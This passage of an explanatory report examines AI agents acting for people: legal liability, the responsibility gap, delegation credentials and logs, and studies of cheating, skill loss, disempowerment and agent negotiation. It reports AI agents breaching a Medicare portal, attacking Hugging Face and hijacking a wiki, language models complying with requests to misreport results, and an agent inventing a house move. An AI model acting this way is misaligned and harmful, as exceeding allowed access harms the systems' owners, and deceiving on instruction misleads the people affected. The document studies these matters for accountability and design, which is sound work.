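Contract law has adapted more easily. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has enacted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or its terms. Each program's actions commit the person who uses it, and the program itself is not a party to the contract. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but the definition is broad enough to include an AI agent.

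The act lets a person undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error promptly and give up any benefit they received. For example, if the landlord types $9,000 when he means $900 and the tenant's agent accepts at once, he may be able to withdraw. The rule gives the tenant no such right when the tenant's own agent makes the error.

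In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether trades made by computer programs were binding. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had cut off the price data that trading programs relied on. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, fell back on prices its programmer had set in advance and sold the currency ether for about 250 times its market value. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. A contract can be void if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. Because programs have no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. They found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and upheld the trades.

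This approach works for a program that always responds to the same data in the same way. It is less useful for an AI agent that devises its own bargaining position, since no programmer chose the price. A model law that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 offers countries another test. Under this test, the other party may not rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. If a tenant's agent offers to settle a $1,200 claim for $12, the landlord should suspect a mistake. An offer of $700 would not arouse suspicion, so the tenant would have to honour it.

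### Laws against blaming the AI

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to place responsibility on its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's site ruled out applying after the trip. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

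Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a company whose agent issues the tickets.

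Some legislatures have ruled out the airline's argument in advance. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. A business accused of breaking consumer protection laws there can't defend itself by showing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act.

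AB 316 bars the defense that an agent caused the harm by itself, but it doesn't make anyone liable. A claimant in California still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that someone else shares the fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. A provider can use this last argument to rely on the agent's autonomy indirectly, by claiming that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act as it did.

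The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so a tenant whose agent gave away $500 in a settlement would have no claim under it.

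### The responsibility gap

Making a company pay is different from showing that somebody deserves blame. In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which no one is truly responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour to a sufficient degree.
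2. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it to that degree.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, some of the harm such machines cause is harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill. The second premise fits AI agents fairly well, since nobody at a provider decides, for example, that a particular agent will describe a stained carpet as spotless.

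A provider may be able to foresee roughly how much harm an agent will cause overall, even if it can't predict the particular acts. Suppose an agent invents a fact in one letter in a thousand. The provider can't predict which letters, but it can expect about a thousand inventions in a million letters. If each does $500 of damage on average, the expected harm is about 50 cents a letter. If a check costing 10 cents a letter would prevent most of that harm, the provider can fairly be blamed for choosing to skip it. Courts often judge negligence in a similar way, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

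Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp defend a more general version of this reply in "The risks of autonomous machines" (2023). They argue that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who allowed an unacceptable risk. In their view, the problem in such cases is a lack of control, and the remedy is to build machines whose risks are acceptable. Users, such as the tenant who switched off the agent's approval requests, can also be indirectly to blame, but a company with a legal department has less excuse than a tenant who trusted an advertisement.

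People who suffer serious harm often want a wrongdoer to punish, and John Danaher pointed out in "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016) that these replies don't provide one. A developer who accepted a small, reasonable risk is not a suitable target, and Danaher worried that the public might punish a scapegoat instead. But people are used to accidents without wrongdoers, and a victim can be owed compensation and an explanation even if no one deserves punishment. Matthias's gap is therefore mostly a lack of anyone to blame for unforeseeable harm, and it narrows as providers collect more evidence of how their agents fail.

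### The moral crumple zone

Danaher's scapegoat is often the nearest human, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) describes operators who take the blame for an accident although they had little control over the system. They protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a collision.

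In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the automated system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about the boredom that sets in when a car nearly always drives itself.

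Approval requests can expose the user of an AI agent to blame for harm they were poorly placed to prevent. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If one of those commands had caused a disaster, the log would have recorded a human's approval. But a mistake that most people make in the same situation is better evidence of a badly designed check than of individual carelessness. An employee whose manager tells them to supervise 20 agents is even more exposed, because they can't reduce the number or slow the agents down. Blame is fairer when the person had the time, information and power to prevent the harm, and companies that add a human approval step should have to show that their approvers have all three.

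### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's own agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In principle, OpenAI should answer for the breach, because it built the agent, ran it and could have stopped it. No outside user was involved, so OpenAI was both provider and principal. But a company can be fully responsible for an act and still not answer for it if the act isn't disclosed to the people with a right to an explanation. Until officials learn of a breach, they can't ask what the agent saw, check whether it left anything behind, or decide whether to warn anyone.

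Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Australian law would govern a prosecution in Australia, but the American hacking statute illustrates the difficulty. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, software cannot be the one that accesses a computer, so if a company's own servers enter a portal, the company would most naturally be treated as the one accessing it. The access must also be intentional. A company that never meant its agent to enter the portal may lack that intent, and a court would not recognise any intent in the agent. Matthias's responsibility gap may therefore exist for crimes that require intent, though a government could still seek compensation or punish a failure to report.

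Disclosure went badly in two other incidents, both involving OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, with the attack peaking between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", to find out whether its own data was affected, Fortune (2026) reports. Soon afterwards, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

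The cases have different causes. In July OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents were doing, and better monitoring would have helped. If the employees' account of the wiki incident is right, the company knew and said nothing, which better monitoring wouldn't fix. A legal duty to notify victims within a fixed number of days, as many countries require after ordinary data breaches, would address that silence and give companies a reason to monitor their agents more closely.

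### Authenticated delegation

Hugging Face and Amazon both had trouble telling whose agent they were dealing with. In "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues propose to fix this by extending the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their system uses three digital credentials. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its provider and known limits. The third, the delegation token, links the other two and states what the agent may do and when that permission expires.

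Digital signatures make the credentials hard to forge. The tenant's device signs the delegation token with a secret key stored on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the token since. Suppose the token allows the agent to file one claim against the landlord, for at most $1,200, before 31 January. When the agent reaches the court's website, the site checks the signatures, the date, the amount, and whether the tenant has cancelled the token. The site can then reject a claim for $1,500 without assessing whether the agent is trustworthy or contacting the tenant.

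In 2025 Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which applies a similar idea to shopping. A user who is present signs the exact contents of the basket, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as the kind of product and a maximum price. In a dispute, the shop, the bank and the user can all consult the same signed document.

Credentials of this kind would have addressed part of Amazon's complaint, since Amazon wants agents to "operate openly". But it also wants them to respect a site's decision not to take part, and an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Agent providers therefore have little reason to adopt credentials unless platforms must admit at least some of the agents that carry them.

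The limits in a token also have to be ones a computer can check, such as "at most $1,200" rather than "keep it friendly." South and colleagues suggest translating instructions in ordinary language into formal permissions that the user can review, but a translation can drop the part the user cared about.

### What a record can and cannot prove

A signed token settles some disputes. It can show that the tenant's key authorised a claim of up to $1,200, that the token was valid on the day, and that the agent stayed within the amount. A log of the agent's actions can add what it did and in what order. To make the log hard to alter, its keeper can give each entry *e*ᵢ a fingerprint *h*ᵢ that depends on the fingerprint before it:

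*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes unpredictably if a single letter of the text changes. Rewriting entry 40 of 300 also changes the fingerprints of the 260 entries after it. An outsider who holds a copy of the original last fingerprint can detect the rewriting.

The signature proves that someone used the key, but a thief or a flatmate may have had the tenant's phone. Even if the tenant signed, they may not have understood the terms or had a real choice. The log can prove that the agent wrote "the carpet was spotless", but proving that this was false takes a photograph of the carpet. A model's explanation of its action is also just text it generated, and may not describe what produced the action.

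Entries in an agent's log can be accurate and still mislead. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's examples, a light on the control panel went out, and operators concluded that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the valve was stuck open. Similarly, "claim submitted" in an agent's log may mean only that the harness sent the form, even if the court's website rejected it a second later.

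A record that an agent stayed within its user's limits does not show that it served the user well. An agent that pays a favoured seller $450 is still within a signed limit of $500, and only a record of the offers it passed over could reveal the bias.

The most serious weakness is that linked fingerprints reveal changes to existing entries but not events that were never logged, and the provider usually decides what to log. An independent record helps. If the court's website has received 14 requests under the tenant's token and the provider's log contains only 12, the provider has to explain the difference. When an agent carries no token, its victim has only its own log to go on. Hugging Face could therefore report a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

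## What delegating does to the person who delegates

Delegating can change the people who do it, and experiments have looked for effects on their honesty, skills, judgment and feeling of being in charge. Dishonesty can be hard to detect from a log, because a tenant who never told an AI agent to lie may have kept the instruction vague to avoid asking for a lie.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more through a machine in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them and instructed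 it in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
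| A program with a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a one as a six, while people who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the program to misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes it morally easier to cheat, because people can benefit from a lie without seeing themselves as liars.

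The lowest figure probably exaggerates the effect, since only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest and people who set the dial at random would have landed on it about 14 per cent of the time. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of classing people as honest or dishonest. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated whichever kind of program they were offered, so people did not seem to seek out the vaguer ones.

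Users instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human delegate and a language model. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they were not significantly more likely to ask the model to cheat than the human. A fourth study taxed people's earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted human delegates to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and models to declare 82.9 per cent. So the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter much more than whether a machine receives it. A tenant who writes "do whatever it takes" is more like someone who turns the dial to profit than someone who sets a rule.

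Human and machine delegates differed much more in how they responded. When told to cheat as much as possible, human delegates complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing lost them money. The language models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Someone who delegates to a person may therefore be refused and think again, and may lose that check when they switch to software.

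The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of them. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message, but a provider can't write such a ban for every possible lie.

Delegating to people can also make selfishness easier. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who chose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. In the paper's own experiment, groups had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. They cooperated more when artificial agents played for them, which may be because choosing a strategy in advance kept people from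 backing out later. Delegation can thus make people behave better when the temptation comes in the middle of a task, but worse when it lets them avoid saying what they want.

### Learning less from delegated work

People often learn a skill by doing work that they could now delegate. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (about 15 percentage points) and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

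The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors taught the programmers without AI how the library worked. This matters for delegation because someone who supervises an AI agent needs to be able to find faults in its work.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Four participants who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able participants may have asked better questions. But the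 results suggest that using AI need not prevent learning. Typing the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits code itself, unlike that assistant, which worked through a chat window. They asked 54 computer science students to build a version of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Some used the agent, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students then answered 12 questions about their own program without access to it, and added new features using only the chatbot for help.

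Students with the agent built better games in less time, but scored much lower on the questions. They did not do much better at adding features, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. Beginners who used the agent submitted games as accurate as those of experienced students but understood them less well, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished games could not have told the two groups apart.

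The students didn't have to maintain the game afterwards and didn't know they would be asked questions, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. The agent also used GPT-4.1, an older model. A better model might write clearer code, but might also give its user even less reason to read it.

Both experiments measured understanding straight after a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found related effects in randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests they had come to expect immediate answers. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether experienced workers lose skills over months of delegating, or how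 quickly they could regain them.

### Feeling in charge and being in charge

Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own actions the sense of agency. One way to measure it is to test how people perceive the time between an action and its effect. In "Voluntary action and conscious awareness" (2002), Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later. People perceived the press and the tone as closer together than they were. When the researchers instead used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

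Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this effect to study automation in "Automation Technology and Sense of Control" (2012). People supervised a simulated aircraft while the computer did varying amounts of the work of avoiding obstacles. The more the computer did, the longer people judged the interval between their action and its result. Some psychologists think the shortened interval reflects a belief that one event caused the other, whether or not anyone intended it, but in this experiment people also reported less control as the computer did more.

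Automation can also make people feel more in control. In an experiment by Wen Wen and colleagues (2015), people pressed keys to steer a moving dot into a square. When the computer ignored their mistaken commands, they reached the square more easily and felt more in control, even though many of their key presses had no effect. They seem to have judged their control partly by how well they did at the task.

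People can even feel that they intended something they did not do. In "Apparent mental causation" (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One person in each pair secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The other person was more likely to report having intended the stop if they heard the word "swan" a few seconds before it, rather than half a minute before or just after.

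These laboratory tasks lasted seconds, so they are only a rough guide to a three-week errand. But they suggest two ways a tenant could misjudge their control over an AI agent. If the agent wins the full deposit, the tenant may feel that they ran the dispute well, even if the agent ignored half of their instructions. If the agent shows them a plan just before carrying it out, they may later remember the plan as their own. Asking users whether they feel in control would miss both mistakes, so a provider would learn more by comparing what users asked for with what the agent did.

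Fiona Draxler and colleagues found in "The AI Ghostwriter Effect" (2024) that people did not feel they owned text an AI system had written for them, but still named themselves as its authors. Users sometimes know what they lose by delegating. Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment said they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred using it because it was quick and easy.

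### Handing over judgment

People can also delegate decisions about what to believe, what is right or what to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Actions taken on the person's behalf count too. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI system to draft a comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a draft that misstates their view. The comment doesn't express what they value, even though they could have written one that did.

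Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using an AI model to rate each conversation. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 that carry this risk. Severe cases of people handing over value judgments or decisions were rarer.

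About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the personal conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word. In others, Claude called someone the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" and the user accepted that judgement.

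Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot. These users had to send the messages themselves, which gave them a last chance to reconsider. They might not have that chance if an AI agent with access to their account sent messages for them.

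Users' ratings are a poor warning signal. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed regret, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the ratings don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. But a company that trained its models only to earn such ratings could end up encouraging people to hand over their judgment.

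Sharma and colleagues don't treat all deference as harmful. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice may be acting on their own values. A tenant who asks an agent whether an offer is legally reasonable is likewise relying on its knowledge. But a tenant who asks whether to forgive the landlord is asking the agent to decide what the tenant cares about.

### What people want to keep for themselves

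In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Only 15 per cent of answers favoured handing over the entire task, and 16 per cent favoured handing over none of it.

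People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less when they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of trust. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

Many survey participants wanted an agent to do much of the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and consider it a common preference. Yet only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. Others may have taken this for granted, but the survey didn't measure how many. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most participants already used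 AI often.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched twenty computer science students give five tasks to OpenClaw, a real agent, and rate it on each from 1 to 5. When it sent an email to a professor without showing it to them first, their trust averaged 3.10 and their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65. When it checked which version of an assignment to submit, a task with higher stakes, the averages were 3.80 and 2.40. The students could verify its choice of file before anything happened, but couldn't take back the email.

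Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret: users object to an action the agent took without permission, even if it was done well. They conclude that unauthorised action bothered students more than imperfect output. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The email task also had the lowest score for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the distrust may reflect a worse result. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and no condition tested how they would react to a clear mistake.

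The task also told students to have the email sent, so the agent had permission in the ordinary sense. One student admitted asking it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. People may therefore understand "send an email" as permission to prepare one, but not to send it without their approval. That expectation is sensible for a message to a professor. But if users had to confirm every small step, they would soon develop approval fatigue and confirm with little thought.

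### Whether lost skills mean lost agency

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop their faculties by making choices: "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." If he is right, a tenant who delegates every dispute may get better results each time while becoming less able to decide what to fight for. In the trials with programmers, people learned less about work they had handed over, which supports part of this argument. The trials didn't test Mill's deeper worry, that people would become worse at forming purposes.

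One reply to concerns about lost skills is that people have always given up some skills to pursue ends they care about more. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. Delegating can also open up new activities. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9 per cent described work they could not do before. These are self-reports, but they fit Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people get results by relying on the abilities of others.

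Both sides could accept that a tenant doesn't need to know how to draft legal letters but does need to be able to tell a good settlement from a bad one. They disagree about whether people can keep that judgement without practising the drafting. Shen and Tamkin's results give some support to each side. Programmers who worked without AI were better at finding faults, apparently because they had dealt with more errors of their own, but some who used AI learned well by asking for explanations.

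The difference can determine whether delegating is worthwhile. Suppose an agent saves the tenant five hours per dispute, worth 125 dollars at 25 dollars an hour. If years of delegating have made the tenant worse at checking, the chance of missing a serious mistake might rise from 5 to 15 per cent. If such a mistake costs 2,000 dollars, the expected cost of each dispute rises by 200 dollars, which is more than the time saved is worth. If the tenant can still check as well as before, or a reliable independent service checks for them, losing the drafting skill does little harm.

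Better studies would have to separate people who already have a skill from people who are still learning it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the distinction between "stock" and "formation". A trainee lawyer who delegates letters may never learn to write them, even if an experienced lawyer who does the same may keep most of the skill. According to that paper, randomised experiments are small and mostly study learners, whereas workplace data come mostly from people who are already skilled. Reassuring results from experienced staff are therefore weak evidence about trainees.

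A useful trial would randomly assign people to delegate part of their work to an AI agent, delegate it to a human assistant, or do it themselves, and would follow all three groups for a year or more. The human assistants matter because people may lose the same skills whoever does the work for them. Researchers could plant errors in the finished work to see who notices them, take the agent away for a week, and measure how long people need to relearn what they have forgotten. They could also record how people used the time they saved and, after showing them their results, ask whether they would choose the same arrangement.

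The loss would be harmful if people missed more of the planted errors, could not recover the skill when they needed it, or adopted the agent's goals and later disowned them. It would be a reasonable trade if they could still judge the work and change course, had used the time for things they valued, and stood by their choice after seeing what they had lost. Their approval alone would not show that the trade was reasonable, since Sharma and colleagues found that people can be pleased with a conversation that misled them.

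## What happens when the other side has an agent too

A tenant who uses an AI agent to recover a $1,200 deposit may gain much less if the landlord uses one too. The tenant's effective power is what they can achieve after other people and their agents respond. When two agents argue over who keeps the deposit, one side can gain only at the other's expense. But agents on both sides can still leave everyone better off if they find a trade that neither person would have bothered to arrange.

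### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

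Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees learned about this difference, and which market was real, only after completing a survey. In the real market, which used only Opus, agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

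Participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus may also have been more likely to sell an item, but that difference was not statistically significant.

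On these estimates, the advantages nearly cancel out when both sides have the stronger model. Two Opus agents would agree on a price only $0.23 higher ($2.68 − $2.45) than two Haiku agents would.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets, but a customer in an ordinary market would see only one set and have even less chance of noticing.

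Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. They also didn't significantly affect the chance of a sale or what buyers paid. With 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and Anthropic notes that an earlier study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' results. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as an exasperated cowboy because its user had asked it to.

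The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading with colleagues and spending money the company had given them. They had little reason to deceive or exploit each other, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would fare against a hostile seller. Even so, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another made up a recent house move while arranging an outing with a dog. Still, 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

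### Who gains in other negotiations

Stronger agents also did better in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a simulation in which nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller's agent was told the wholesale cost. When a weak model sold to DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, the average price was 7 to 14 per cent lower than when R1 was on both sides. When a weak model bought from R1, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more.

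These percentages understate the harm to sellers, because a seller's costs stay the same when the price falls. A shop that buys a laptop for $800 and sells it for $1,000 loses half its profit if the price falls by 10 per cent. But the averages cover only the 39 combinations of product and budget on which every pair of models reached a deal, and expensive property dominates the averages.

Agents in the simulation also made mistakes that would have cost their users money. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, the highest rate of the nine models. Agents with large budgets bargained less and got smaller discounts on the same products, and some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. All these models are now old, and most of the stronger ones rarely exceeded their budgets.

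But a more capable agent does not always get a larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, but the seller did not.

The models' capability mainly affected how much profit there was to divide. The most capable group achieved 98.9 per cent of the maximum possible combined profit, compared with 91.0 per cent for the least capable. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable never did.

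The company that made the model was a better predictor of how the buyer and seller split the profit. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the combined profit was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the profit when it sold to the other companies' leading models.

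These results are compatible with Project Deal, which compared two models from one company. Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models took a larger share. But someone who switches to a more capable model from another company could end up with less. Liang and Xu did not test Claude, and their ranking of companies may not last because an update can change how a provider's models bargain.

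Instructions mattered much more in Liang and Xu's experiment than in Project Deal, because they set how patient each agent was. An agent with a patience of 0.9 valued a dollar agreed one round later at 90 cents, and one with a patience of 0.4 valued it at 40 cents. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in profit shares that the experiment's design could explain. A company could therefore benefit from telling its agent to act as if it can wait, even if it can't. But a real opponent might suspect a bluff, whereas the agents in the experiment were certain of each other's patience.

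### When both sides gain

Transaction costs are the time and money that people spend finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement. Suppose a bookshelf is worth $15 to its owner and $25 to someone across town. A sale at $20 would leave each of them $5 better off. But if each spends 20 minutes searching and haggling, and their time is worth $25 an hour, they use about $17 of time to gain $10. If agents cut this to two minutes each, the cost falls below $2 and the sale becomes worthwhile.

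Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make many new trades worthwhile by lowering these costs. An agent can also negotiate with many people at once and start much earlier than a person would, for example by looking for a summer rental a year and a half in advance.

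The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy enough, people could privately settle many conflicts that governments now settle with rules. For example, a factory could pay its neighbours to accept some smoke, or the neighbours could pay the factory to pollute less. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could make this practical. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the example of a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent sets a charge for diesel trucks using their street, and a delivery truck's agent compares the charge with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents waive the charge.

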